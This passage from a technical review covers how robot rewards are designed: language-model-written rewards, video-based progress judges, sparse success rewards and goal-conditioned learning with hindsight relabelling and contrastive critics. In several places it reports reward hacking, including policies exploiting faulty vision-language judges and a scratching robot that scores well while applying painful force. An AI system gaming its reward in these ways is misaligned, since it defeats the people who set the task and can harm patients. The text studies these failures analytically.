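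In one of the patient-care tasks, a robot has to scratch an itch on a simulated patient's arm. At one point, one policy pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. It still scored well on the reference reward, even though that reward includes terms for contact force. The benchmark's separate measure of patients' preferences gave it a poor score.

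The scratching case is the more worrying of the two, because an odd walk may be harmless. The humanoid result is also less striking because nearly all the policies looked unnatural, whether they scored well or badly. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids, 70 were the lowest possible. The nine high scorers, like the scripted hopping and rocking policies, show that a policy can earn most of the reward without moving as people expect, but they don't show that optimizing the reward made the movement worse.

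The study is small. Both raters helped write the paper and knew its purpose, although they did not know which method had produced each clip. They agreed well on completion (a rank correlation of 0.83 across only 24 clips that both rated) but less well on naturalness (0.54 across only 17). All the humanoid clips came from two tasks, and the team did not vary the language model that wrote and judged the rewards.

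Across all the benchmarks, only 11 of the 75 clips that scored high on completion scored low on naturalness. For tasks whose outcome is easy to see on video, such as those with a button or a drawer, raters' judgments of completion had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score. The correlation fell to 0.36 for patient care and 0.26 for the humanoid. Contact force is invisible on video, and the speed of a flailing robot is hard to judge.

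A model that judges from video has the same limitation. On low-scoring policies, the vision-language judge was about as accurate as the human raters. On high-scoring ones, its ratings differed from the benchmark's score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on this judge may therefore lose useful guidance just as its policies become good.

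### Scoring progress from the order of frames

Using a model as the judge predates these video systems. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, described a negotiating style to GPT-3, or gave it a few examples, and used its yes-or-no verdict on each negotiation as the reward. Each task still needed its own code to turn the episode into text and the verdict into a number. Video removes the need to describe the episode. It also makes training labels easy to get, because in a recording of someone doing a task successfully, later frames usually show more progress than earlier ones.

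In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording and labelled them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. They trained a vision-language model to predict the label from the frame and a description of the task. In a ten-second recording of an arm lifting a cube, the frame at five seconds gets 0.5. Nobody has to label frames by hand, but the labels are crude because they depend only on elapsed time. If the arm pauses between the fourth and seventh seconds, the label rises from 0.4 to 0.7 while the picture stays the same.

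The trained model's progress score was within 0.2 of the label about half the time. A policy that had learned by imitation succeeded on 55.6% of simulated tasks, and further training with this score as the reward raised its success rate to 58.9%. Using the simulator's own reward, which relies on information that a camera doesn't provide, gave 60.7%. These differences are not much larger than the variation between test runs, and Wu and colleagues trained only one policy for each condition.

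The results on physical robots were more impressive. Wu and colleagues had a specially trained vision-language model score 60 recorded attempts at each of four tasks, then trained the policy to copy the better ones. Success at opening a drawer rose from 28 to 37 out of 60, and success at pulling a tissue from a box rose from 5 to 53. When they used scores from the same model without the special training, the policy succeeded 57 times on the tissue task but only 11 times on the drawer.

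Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Then-Act*, avoid asking for an absolute score. They shuffle the frames of an expert video, keeping the first in place, and train a model to put the rest back in order. Afterwards the model receives shuffled frames from the agent's own recent behaviour. The agent's reward is the Spearman correlation between the model's order and the true one:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

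Here n is the number of frames to be ordered, and d is the difference between a frame's true position and the position the model gives it. With four frames, swapping the middle two gives ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, and reversing all four gives ρ = −1. The agent earns reward when its behaviour looks to the model like progress on a task.

Maksyuta and colleagues tested this on Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle game. Agents rewarded this way solved one of the harder levels 72% of the time, against 7% for agents rewarded only for finishing it. On Kirby, which requires longer play, they did worse, succeeding 7% of the time against 40% for agents rewarded only for finishing. A model trained on videos of robot arms also worked as a judge for Catrap, so some of what it learned about progress carries over to scenes that look completely different.

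The method has the same loophole as careless reward shaping. Maksyuta and colleagues built a recording that repeatedly moves forward and then reverses, and found that the reward kept accumulating if the model was given only a few frames at a time. Giving it more frames reduces the problem, but giving it very many weakens the signal. On simulated robot tasks, the model sometimes gave high scores to failed attempts that looked plausible.

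All these methods need recordings of success. Wu and colleagues use videos that show successful or exemplary attempts and come with task descriptions. They call the videos unlabelled, but this report counts them as demonstrations of named tasks. The last frame can be labelled 1 only because the recording is known to end in success. In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) propose a simpler scheme that compares the final image of an attempt with the final images of successful demonstrations given by people. They have not yet trained a robot with it.

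Reward models also need examples of failure in their training data. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) reports that models trained only on successful demonstrations could not identify failures, and it adds failed attempts that begin from the same starting conditions. *Event2Reward* (2026) likewise adds stalls, drops and recoveries from real robot runs. With suitable training, a model can detect such events. In examples from *Robometer* (2026), predicted progress falls sharply when the robot drops or spills something.

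General-purpose models make cruder mistakes. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to a robot that had left a drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that had opened it. An occasional wrong score does little harm when evaluating a finished robot, but during training the agent can learn to exploit it. According to *SOLE-R1* (2026), such reward hacking is the main way training fails when models such as GPT-5 and Gemini provide the reward.

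### Twenty assembly tasks and one success test

The dense reward may be unnecessary. In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on a board that NIST, the US standards agency, designed to test robots' assembly skills. The board has 20 tasks, including inserting pegs, meshing gears, plugging in connectors and threading nuts. Some parts are 4 millimetres across. The agent receives a reward of 1 when the part is within 1 millimetre of its finished position, and the attempt then ends. A small penalty discourages large commands, fast joint movements and high torque, but nothing rewards partial progress.

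An untrained arm would almost never thread a nut by luck, so Zhang and colleagues start attempts from a large stored collection of states. In some, the part is loose on the table; in others, it is already in the gripper or the assembly is nearly finished. From a nearly finished state, a clumsy agent sometimes succeeds, and once it can do the last step, it can learn the step before. In the earlier example of ten correct actions in a row, with five choices each time, an agent that starts with nine already done succeeds by chance once in five attempts instead of once in 9.8 million.

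The training program also chooses which starting states to practise. If the agent has recently succeeded from state i in a fraction pᵢ of attempts, the program selects that state with a probability proportional to

ε + √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)),

where ε is a small number that keeps every state in use. Leaving ε aside, a state that the agent solves half the time gets a weight of 0.5, and one that it solves 99% of the time gets about 0.1. Practice therefore concentrates on states that are neither hopeless nor already easy, and it moves to harder ones as the agent improves.

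Zhang and colleagues compared this reward with a denser one that adds small bonuses for bringing the hand near the part and for turning the part the right way. They also compared one policy for all 20 tasks with a separate policy for each.

| Reward | One policy for all tasks | Separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 98.2% | 81.4% |
| Success plus bonuses | 17.8% | 78.3% |

The single policy with the success-only reward did best and needed about 410 GPU-hours, compared with 16,100 for the 20 separate policies. It also learned three tasks with very small parts that the separate policies almost never solved. In another experiment, policies received a reward only when all the parts, up to ten, were in place, in any order. These policies succeeded 84% of the time with ten parts. The policies also learned some useful ways to handle parts without being given instructions. For instance,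 when the single-part policy is holding a peg by the middle, it puts the peg down and picks it up again near one end, which leaves enough of the peg free to insert.

The 98.2% is an average over every kind of starting state, including nearly finished assemblies, so it overstates how often the arm would succeed from a loose part. The comparison with bonuses also tests only one dense reward, with weights that Zhang and colleagues took from an earlier system. They suggest that the dense reward did worse because its bonuses favour different partial solutions for different parts. The arm may also have learned to delay success, since success ends the attempt and stops the bonuses. Wang and colleagues warn of this effect when a reward gives a bonus at every step. With far more parallel simulation, the success rate with the dense reward recovered to 77.4%, still well below the 97.4% for success alone.

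Despite these qualifications, AlphaNIST is strong evidence against the claim that sparse rewards are too rare to learn from. It also weakens the claim that every task needs its own reward, because the same reward rule works for a nut, a gear and an electrical connector.

That rule is short because its designers built so much around it. They needed accurate models of every part, the exact finished position of each one, and a simulator that could run tens of thousands of robots at once. They limited speed and torque so that the simulated arm could not exploit movements a real arm could not make. They also had to create the starting states, which the *AlphaNIST* project page distinguishes from demonstrations. The states contain no actions to copy, but they put the agent in places it would take a very long time to reach by itself.

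Much of this is hard to reproduce outside a simulator. A physical robot cannot begin an attempt with a nut halfway down a bolt unless someone puts it there, and it needs a sensor that can detect whether a part is within a millimetre of its correct position. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested the policy on a physical board.

### The work that moves to the evaluator

Booth and colleagues found that people did badly at choosing reward terms, guessing their weights and revising them after each failure. Automated methods can now do this work, so there is little reason for a person to do it by hand when the task has a good simulator and a clear success test.

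Someone still has to decide what counts as success and make sure that the evaluator can detect it. In the BIRD experiments, the vision-language judge scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and some task descriptions were wrong. People noticed the hidden outcomes when they watched the clips, and had those clips rendered again. An automated loop would have kept tuning its rewards to the faulty judgements.

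How much work remains in defining success depends on the task. When a robot arm puts a gear on a shaft, success is easy to check, and few people care how the gear got there as long as the arm stayed within its limits. A robot that washes a patient can finish the job and still hurt someone, so its evaluator has to measure force, comfort and whatever else matters to the patient. Listing these criteria is much the same problem as writing a good reward function. Stating the task as a goal to reach doesn't remove the problem, because a picture of a clean patient doesn't show how hard the robot pressed.

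Automating reward design also requires many trials. Eureka trains hundreds of policies for a task, and AlphaNIST runs tens of thousands of simulated arms. Where no simulator is good enough and real trials are slow or dangerous, the most plentiful data may be recordings of what robots have already done. Many of these recordings don't name the task and may not show it succeeding. The methods that score video by its progress cannot use them as they are, because those methods require video known to end with the task finished.

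## What it means to reach a goal

A recording with no task label still shows which states the robot reached, and those states can serve as goals. The only instruction a goal-conditioned policy needs is a state, or part of one, which it then tries to reach. Success can be defined in different ways. A robot told to get a cube to a point above a shelf could carry it there and hold it, or throw it through the point. Some definitions of reaching a goal rate these equally, and others rate the throw higher.

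### Goals, tolerances and policies

A goal usually describes only part of a state. The *goal space* is the set of all goals that someone could give the agent, and a map φ takes each state s to φ(s), the part of s that goals describe. If goals are cube positions, φ(s) is the cube's three coordinates and leaves out the rest of the state, such as the positions and velocities of the robot arm's joints. If goals are complete states, φ(s) = s.

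A robot almost never puts a cube at exactly the right point, so the definition also needs a tolerance ε. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026), in *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, count the agent as being at goal g whenever

‖φ(s) − g‖ ≤ ε,

which means that the distance between φ(s) and the goal is at most ε. The states that pass this test form the *goal region*. In *PathBridger* (2026) each goal is itself a complete state, and φ applies to both states before the comparison. With a tolerance of 2 centimetres, every state with the cube within 2 centimetres of the target is in the region, whatever the arm is doing and however fast the cube is moving.

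A single goal-conditioned policy π(a | s, g) can then move the cube left or right depending on g. It is trained to achieve a high average score over many goals.

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm for goals that change while the agent is running. It beat ordinary Q-learning in a simulated world with some randomness, and what it learned for one goal helped with others. Bohlinger and Peters (2026), in *ChronoSRL*, credit Kaelbling with showing that a single observed step can update the estimated number of steps remaining to many goals at once. Reaching a goal here meant reaching it fast. *Hierarchical Distance to Goal*, which describes a related algorithm of Kaelbling's, defines a "goal of achievement" as a state the agent should reach as quickly as possible.

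Horde, a system from 2011, kept a separate value function for each goal and trained them all on one stream of experience. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) replaced these with a single function V(s, g), which estimates the value of any state for any goal. In one test, they trained it on the correct values for goals in three rooms of a four-room grid. A policy that followed the learned values could also reach goals in the fourth room. The training data included states from that room but no goals there, and goals and states were represented in the same way.

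### Arriving, arriving soon and staying

Let T be the first step at which the agent is in the goal region, with T = ∞ if it never gets there. Three criteria are in common use:

- *arrival*: P(T < ∞), the probability of ever reaching the goal, or P(T ≤ H) if there is a limit of H steps
- *speed*: E[γᵀ], where an attempt that never arrives counts as 0
- *discounted occupancy*: (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ is in the goal region), summed over all steps t from 0 onwards.

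The factor 1 − γ scales occupancy to between 0 and 1, so an agent that is at the goal at every step scores 1.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and three policies try to get the cube to the point above the shelf. Policy A throws the cube, which passes through the point at step 2 and never returns. Policy B carries the cube there by step 4 and holds it. Policy C snatches at the cube. With probability 0.8, it has the cube at the point at step 1 and holds it there. Otherwise, it knocks the cube off the table and can't recover it.

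| Policy | Arrival | Speed | Discounted occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: throws | 1 | 0.81 | 0.081 |
| B: carries and holds | 1 | 0.656 | 0.656 |
| C: snatches and holds, if it works | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

A's speed score is 0.9², and its occupancy is 0.1 × 0.9² because the cube spends only one step at the goal. B's speed score is 0.9⁴, and its occupancy is 0.1 × (0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + …), which also equals 0.9⁴. The two scores are equal for any policy that stays at the goal once it arrives, and any gap between them measures how much occupancy the agent loses by leaving.

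Policies A and B tie on arrival, A scores highest on speed, and C scores highest on occupancy. C's lead depends on the discount factor. Above about γ = 0.93, the patient policy B overtakes C on both speed and occupancy, and at γ = 0.99, B scores 0.96 and C scores 0.79.

A high speed score guarantees some reliability. *SUN* (2026) proves that the probability of arriving within n steps is at least the speed score minus γⁿ⁺¹. For policy C and 20 steps, this lower bound is 0.72 − 0.11 = 0.61. The true probability is 0.8, so the bound is correct but loose.

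The choice between speed and occupancy can depend on whether an attempt ends at the goal. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it is in the goal region. If the attempt ends on first entry, as in *PathBridger*, the agent collects the reward at most once, and its return is higher the sooner it arrives. If the attempt continues, the agent collects the reward on every step it stays, and its return equals the occupancy up to a factor of 1 − γ. The AlphaNIST assembly tasks end on success, which does little harm because a peg stays in its hole once inserted.

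*Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) proves that different criteria for reaching a goal can have different optimal policies in the same environment. In its example, an agent must cross a river by a jump that rarely succeeds or by a bridge that takes longer. If it has too little time to use the bridge, it should jump.

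They also find that the same policies are optimal for speed and for occupancy if a goal specifies the whole state, the agent has unlimited time, and a policy's rule does not change over time. Every arrival then leaves the agent in the same situation, so it could take A's quick route and afterwards do whatever B does to stay. That combination would score 0.81 on both criteria. In the cube example, A and B conflict because φ includes the cube's position but not its velocity. A cube in flight and a cube at rest can both match the goal, but a robot that has thrown the cube can no longer hold it still.

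### Agents that arrive and fall over

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues met this conflict in trained agents. Their method borrows from survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for something to happen. For each future step, the critic estimates the chance that the agent reaches the goal at that step, given that it has not done so already. From these chances it calculates P(T > t), the probability that the agent is still on its way after step t, and the value of an action is

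Q = − Σ γᵗ P(T > t).

This is the negative of the discounted number of steps the agent spends on the way to the goal. It is −(1 + 0.9) = −1.9 for policy A and −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) ≈ −3.44 for policy B, so it ranks the faster policy, A, higher.

The experiments used simulated bodies, and each attempt lasted 1,000 steps. A humanoid with this objective and a 32-layer network reached its goal in every attempt but spent almost no time there, because it lunged at the target at full speed and fell over. A smaller, four-layer network had reached the goal in fewer than 40% of attempts, so the larger one was much better at the stated objective but no better at standing at the goal. A robot arm pushing a cube succeeded about 90% of the time, but it hit the cube so hard that the cube slid past the target. A four-legged "ant" in a maze also overshot, but its body was stable enough for it to turn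 round, come back and spend more than 800 steps at the goal.

The remedy was to count the goal as reached only after k consecutive steps in the goal region. With k = 32, the humanoid slowed down as it approached its goal and spent nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps there. With k = 20, the arm spent about 800 steps at its goal.

To see how large k has to be, Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues measured how likely an agent was to be outside the region after it had met the k-step rule, taking the worst moment of the attempt. With k = 1 this probability, p, was close to 1 for both the arm and the humanoid. For the arm it fell to 0.30 at k = 4 and to almost nothing at k = 32. For the humanoid it stayed near 1 up to k = 8 and was still 0.43 at k = 32. A cube on a table stays put, whereas a humanoid has to keep balancing. They also prove that

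average steps at the goal ≥ (1 − p) × (H − average steps needed to meet the rule).

If a humanoid with p = 0.43 needs 200 steps on average, it spends at least 0.57 × 800 = 456 steps at the goal.

Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues then compared the survival method with contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the critic learns to distinguish states that followed an action from states drawn at random. Across 12 tasks, the survival method spent clearly more time at the goal on seven, roughly matched the contrastive method on four and did worse on one, a hard pushing task in which the arm rarely touched the cube while exploring. On long-horizon locomotion tasks with stable bodies, it spent 2 to 8 times as long at the goal as the contrastive method, using networks half as deep. When a large maze was made four times its normal size, the contrastive agent's success rate fell below 30%, while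 the survival agent's stayed above 80%.

These gains do not show that the k-step rule is a better criterion than occupancy, because contrastive learning did worse even though it already aims at occupancy, which is close to what the comparison measured. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues attribute the difference to the contrastive training objective, which pushes the network's representations of similar states apart. The discount factors may also matter. According to Bohlinger and Peters, the published contrastive method uses 0.99, whereas the survival method uses 0.999 on most tasks. The evidence that the criterion itself matters comes from changing k within one method.

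Bohlinger and Peters, who propose a rival method, retrained both methods with their published settings. With eight-layer networks, every method got the humanoid to its goal in more than 90% of attempts, but the survival agent then lost over 40% of the attempt to falls, even with k = 32. In the hardest ant maze, it reached the goal in 34% of attempts, against 41% for contrastive learning. These figures do not contradict the original paper, whose main results came from 32-layer networks, but the arm results do. In the rerun, the survival agent spent fewer than 100 steps at the goal on both pushing tasks, while contrastive agents spent several hundred. The original paper reports about 800 steps for the survival agent on the easier task, even with four layers. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

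ChronoSRL, the rival method, has its critic separately predict arrival at the goal and time spent near it, and the policy maximises a weighted sum of the two. Without the prediction of time near the goal, the humanoid reached its goal in 98% of attempts but lost 426 of the 1,000 steps to falls. With it, the humanoid lost 106 steps. Both versions kept the 32-step rule, so the added prediction supplements that rule.

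### Is a goal just another reward?

A sceptic could object that none of this avoids reward functions, because naming a goal is only another way of writing one. Mathematically, the objection is correct. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, point out that when there are separate, countable states, maximising discounted occupancy is the same as maximising the return from a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. *FOCA* (2026) gives the version for goals that describe part of a state:

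r = (1 − γ) if the next state matches the goal, and 0 otherwise.

Under this reward, policy B gets 0.1 for every step it holds the cube in place. If the first reward comes at step 4, the discounted sum of these rewards is the 0.656 in the table.

With continuous positions, the agent almost never matches the goal exactly, so this reward would always be 0. The equivalent reward is then a probability density, p(g | s, a), which is high when the action is likely to land the agent very near the goal. Suppose a robot pushes a cube along a line towards the spot it aims for, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 centimetre. A push aimed at the goal gets a reward of 0.40, one aimed 2 centimetres short gets 0.054, and one aimed 5 centimetres short gets about 0.0000015. Near misses are therefore rewarded, by an amount that depends on the robot's inaccuracy. A designer would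 need a precise model of the robot's movements to write this reward as code. Bortkiewicz and colleagues define the reward in their benchmark this way, but their agent never receives it. Its critic instead estimates relative occupancy directly from the states that trajectories reached.

The designer therefore no longer writes bonuses for partial progress, weights to balance them, penalties to close loopholes or new reward code for each task. Liu and colleagues also use no demonstrations or easier practice goals. They tested their contrastive agent on three robot-arm tasks and a maze. A random policy solved none of these in at least 40 million steps. The agent, given only the final goal, first succeeded after an average of 3,197 to 15,895 attempts, depending on the task.

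Four choices remain, and each can go wrong in ways that resemble a bad reward.

Bohlinger and Peters trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, using body velocities as the goal space. With two contrastive methods, the robot learned to fall in the commanded direction, which briefly gives the body roughly the right velocity. Its attempts ended after 32 to 41 steps, sooner than the 54 steps it took to fall over when the policy sent no commands.

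In another Go2 task, the goal was a position and a heading. Bohlinger and Peters encoded the heading as its cosine and sine, each multiplied by 0.3, and set the goal's tolerance to 0.5. A robot standing exactly on the target could therefore face about 113 degrees away from the commanded heading and still count as having reached the goal. The 0.3 is a hand-picked weight on heading relative to position, much like the weights in a reward function.

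Liu and colleagues treat the discount factor γ as part of the problem description, and changing it does change the task. An agent that reaches the goal at step 200 and stays there has an occupancy of 0.82 if γ = 0.999 and 0.13 if γ = 0.99. If it reaches the goal at step 400 instead, its occupancy is 0.67 or 0.02. With the lower discount factor, the agent has very little to gain from a distant goal.

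Schaul and colleagues set aside "the thorny issue of where goals come from". Someone has to express the task as a goal state, which may not be possible, and many methods also need goals to practise on. Bortkiewicz and colleagues list the assumption that training goals are readily available as a limitation of their benchmark. For example, their humanoid practised on targets 1 to 5 metres away before its test at 5 metres.

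To get movements suitable for a real robot, the Go2, Bohlinger and Peters also took 23 penalty terms from an existing reward function and converted them into time. A step with a penalty counts as longer than one step, so the agent learns to avoid it. The robot still walked to its goals backwards until they added a further penalty for doing so. With this penalty, robots that were learning to climb boxes flipped over at the edge of any box 4 centimetres high or more. Bohlinger and Peters removed the backwards-walking penalty for that task, and the robots climbed mostly backwards.

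On the velocity task, ChronoSRL's error in tracking the commanded forward speed was about 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second. A standard method with the full hand-written reward had an error of 0.085 with the same amount of training and 0.07 with twice as much. For legged robots, whose designers already have a reward function that works, switching to goals has so far saved only some of the work and made the result less accurate.

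## How unlabelled trajectories teach goal-reaching

A robot arm tries to push a cube 30 centimetres, but the cube stops after 20. The recording still contains a series of commands that moves a cube 20 centimetres. Hindsight relabelling treats a result the robot reached as if it had been the goal, so this recording becomes a successful example of a 20-centimetre push. Any trajectory can be turned into examples of reaching goals this way, even if nobody knows what the robot was trying to do.

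An agent can calculate rewards from these examples, copy their actions, or train a critic to predict where actions lead. The choice matters most when luck affects the outcome, because copying can then teach the wrong action.

### Replaying an attempt with a new goal

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. A standard algorithm learns little from the miss, but the same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right. Their method applies this reasoning to a goal-conditioned policy and a critic Q(s, a, g):

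1. The agent receives a goal, runs its current policy with some added noise, and records the trajectory.
2. It stores every step in a memory called the replay buffer, along with the goal and the reward. The reward is −1 if the step ends away from the goal and 0 if it ends there.
3. It picks one or more states that the trajectory reached, stores the steps again with these as goals, and recalculates the rewards.
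4. It trains the critic and the policy on random samples from the buffer, using temporal-difference learning.

For the cube that stopped short, the buffer would contain both of these reward columns:

| Movement of the cube | Reward if the goal is 30 cm | Reward if the goal is 20 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 → 8 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 8 → 15 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 15 → 20 cm | −1 | 0 |

The new column is valid because the goal affects which commands the agent chooses, but not how the cube responds to them. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy would not have chosen. The method still uses a very simple reward function, which checks whether a state meets a goal and works unchanged for every goal.

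Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a puzzle in which the agent must turn one random string of bits into another by flipping one bit at a time. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits, which gives 8,192 possible strings. With relabelling, it solved the puzzle with up to 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ strings. At that size the agent almost never reaches the target by luck, but every attempt ends at some string, and the network can generalise from the strings it has reached to one it has never seen.

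They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air. The algorithm solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. Half the training attempts at lifting began with the box already in the grip, although the team later found this unnecessary if some of the goals lay on the table. The lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials on a physical robot, and in all five after retraining with noisy position readings.

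Rewards based on the distance between the object and the goal did much worse. None of the versions tested solved any of the tasks, with or without relabelling, and some agents learned to leave the box alone because clumsy pushes lowered their reward.

Replay goals worked best when they were four or eight randomly chosen later states from the same trajectory. Performance fell with more than eight because too little of the buffer still had the original goals. Vazaios (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found a similar trade-off after adding relabelling to an algorithm like AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program. The agent struggled to learn from sparse rewards when it had too few relabelled examples, but too many made it forget past experience and become less stable.

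### Copying the actions that led somewhere

Relabelling can also do without the critic. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, treat every trajectory as a demonstration of how to reach the states in it. Their agent pursues a goal, records what happens, and pairs each state with every later state in the same trajectory. If the cube was at 8 centimetres and later at 20, the action taken at 8 centimetres becomes an example of what to do there when the goal is 20. Training then adjusts the policy to maximise

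Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ, g = sₜ₊ₕ),

summed over all such pairs, where h is the number of steps between the two states. This makes the recorded actions more probable, as in behaviour cloning. The agent collects new trajectories with the improved policy and repeats the process. A single trajectory of 50 steps provides 1,225 examples.

This treats every recorded route as a good one, which is reasonable only because Ghosh and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the agent is at the goal when time runs out. A roundabout route is then as good as a direct one, so a trajectory that missed its intended goal can still be a perfect demonstration of how to reach the state where it ended. If speed counted, many of these demonstrations would be poor. In practice the trained agents moved fairly directly, perhaps because one network had to choose actions for every time limit.

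On five simulated tasks, including pushing an object and landing a spacecraft, relabelled imitation generally did as well as or better than hindsight experience replay and PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, though PPO was slightly better at opening a door. Relabelled imitation was also less sensitive to its settings than hindsight experience replay, which has to train a critic as well as a policy.

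Ghosh and colleagues prove that imitation can find the best policy even from a fixed dataset, provided that every action has a predictable result and the data covers all possible actions. Their guarantee for unpredictable environments is much weaker because it includes a penalty of 4T(T − 1)α², where T is the number of steps and α is the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. For 50 steps and a difference of one percentage point, the penalty is 0.98. The guarantee is for a success probability, which cannot exceed 1, so it has little practical value unless the policy barely changes.

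### Telling real futures from random ones

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, keep the critic but train it without rewards. Contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish pairs that belong together from pairs that do not. Here, a pair belongs together if the state really followed the action:

1. Draw a state s and the action a that the agent took there from the recordings.
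2. Draw a number of steps k, with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, and take the state that came k steps later in the same trajectory.
3. Mix this state with other states drawn at random. In practice, these are the later states that belong to other examples in the same training batch.
4. Adjust the critic so that it gives the true later state a higher score than the others.

With γ = 0.9, the true state is one step ahead 10% of the time, two steps ahead 9% of the time, and ten steps ahead on average. This rule draws each state in proportion to its discounted occupancy, so a state that the agent soon reaches and stays in is often drawn as the true state.

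The critic consists of two networks. One turns the state and action into a list of numbers u(s, a), and the other turns the goal into a list v(g) of the same length. The score is usually their inner product, f(s, a, g) = u(s, a) · v(g), which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Some versions use a distance instead:

f(s, a, g) = −‖u(s, a) − v(g)‖.

The minus sign is needed because the policy chooses actions with high scores, and the score should be highest when the two lists are closest.

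One common training objective is the *InfoNCE loss*. For a batch of N state-action pairs, where gᵢ is the state that really followed pair i, it is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(sᵢ, aᵢ, gⱼ) ].

The fraction is the probability that the critic assigns to the true state among the N candidates. Suppose there are three candidates, and the critic scores the true one 2 and the others 1 and 0. The probability is then 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67, and this example adds 0.41 to the sum. If all three had the same score, it would add 1.10.

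#### What the ideal critic measures

Let p(g | s, a) be how often g comes up as the later state after action a in state s, and let p(g) be how often it comes up across all the recordings. If one candidate is the true later state and the rest are random, Bayes' rule makes the probability that a candidate g is the true one proportional to

p(g | s, a) / p(g).

A state that follows this action more often than it follows actions in general is a likely answer. The loss is lowest when the critic's probabilities match these, so the ideal critic is

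f*(s, a, g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g) − log c(s, a).

Here c(s, a) can be any positive number, because adding the same amount to all the candidates' scores leaves the fraction in the loss unchanged. This is a problem for choosing actions, because the scores for one action could all rise by 5 without affecting the loss, and the policy would then favour that action whatever the goal. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a small penalty, 0.01 × (log Σⱼ exp f(s, a, gⱼ))², which pushes c towards the same value for every state and action. Their main version instead trains the critic to classify each pair separately as real or random, so c is no longer arbitrary.

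The remaining quantity p(g | s, a) is the discounted occupancy of the goal after the action, which is also the value Q(s, a, g) under the goal-reaching reward. With c fixed at 1, the ideal critic becomes

f*(s, a, g) = log Q(s, a, g) − log p(g).

The term log p(g) depends only on the goal, which is fixed when the agent chooses an action, so it shifts every action's score by the same amount. Neither this shift nor the logarithm changes the order of the actions. The action with the highest score therefore also has the highest Q, even though nobody has specified a reward and the critic never has to estimate p(g).

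This Q assumes that the agent keeps behaving as it did in the recordings after it takes the action. It is a Monte Carlo estimate, so it does not join parts of different recordings. A contrastive critic trained on the earlier dataset of eight lifting attempts would learn that lowering the hand does not lead to a lifted cube. C-learning, a related method, combines the same kind of comparison with temporal-difference learning.

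#### How well it works

Eysenbach and colleagues compared their contrastive method with hindsight replay, relabelled imitation and a model that predicts future states directly. Only the contrastive method learned to move a block from one bin to another when the agent received exact positions. With camera images, the contrastive method succeeded less than half the time on this task and on one of the pushing tasks, but the other methods made no progress on either. The direct model did best at walking the simulated ant through a maze, where a goal was two coordinates. In another test, on a pushing task, the contrastive method performed better once goals had four or more dimensions.

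Learning from images also made the policy fragile to some changes in appearance. One policy pushed a black object to its goal 78% of the time and a red one 73% of the time, but its success rate fell to zero when the table changed from white to yellow.

The test closest to learning from unlabelled recordings uses fixed data from the ant maze. The agent cannot correct its critic by acting, so Eysenbach and colleagues also trained the policy to stay close to the recorded actions. The table shows success rates in per cent for the five-critic version of their method, relabelled imitation, and IQL, an offline method that uses rewards and temporal-difference learning but no goal relabelling.

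| Dataset | Relabelled imitation | Contrastive | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, "play" | 58.1 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| Medium maze, "diverse" | 67.3 | 71.5 | 70.0 |
| Large maze, "play" | 32.4 | 48.6 | 39.6 |
| Large maze, "diverse" | 36.9 | 54.1 | 47.5 |

The method's lead over relabelled imitation is large in three of the four rows, but its lead over IQL is small in the medium mazes. The figures for both comparison methods come from earlier papers. Still, the method matched or beat IQL without using the rewards that IQL had.

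### Chance and habit

An example shows why comparing actions can work better than copying them. Suppose a dataset contains 100 one-action attempts from the same state. In 90 of them, the robot took a bad action that reaches the goal with probability 0.2. In the other 10, it took a good action that reaches the goal with probability 0.8. Suppose also that each action succeeded as often as expected, so the dataset contains 18 successes from the bad action and 8 from the good one.

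| | Bad action | Good action |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 90 | 10 |
| Attempts that reach the goal | 18 | 8 |
| Probability under relabelled imitation | 69% | 31% |
| Q, the chance of reaching the goal | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Ideal critic's score, log Q − log p(g) | −0.26 | 1.12 |

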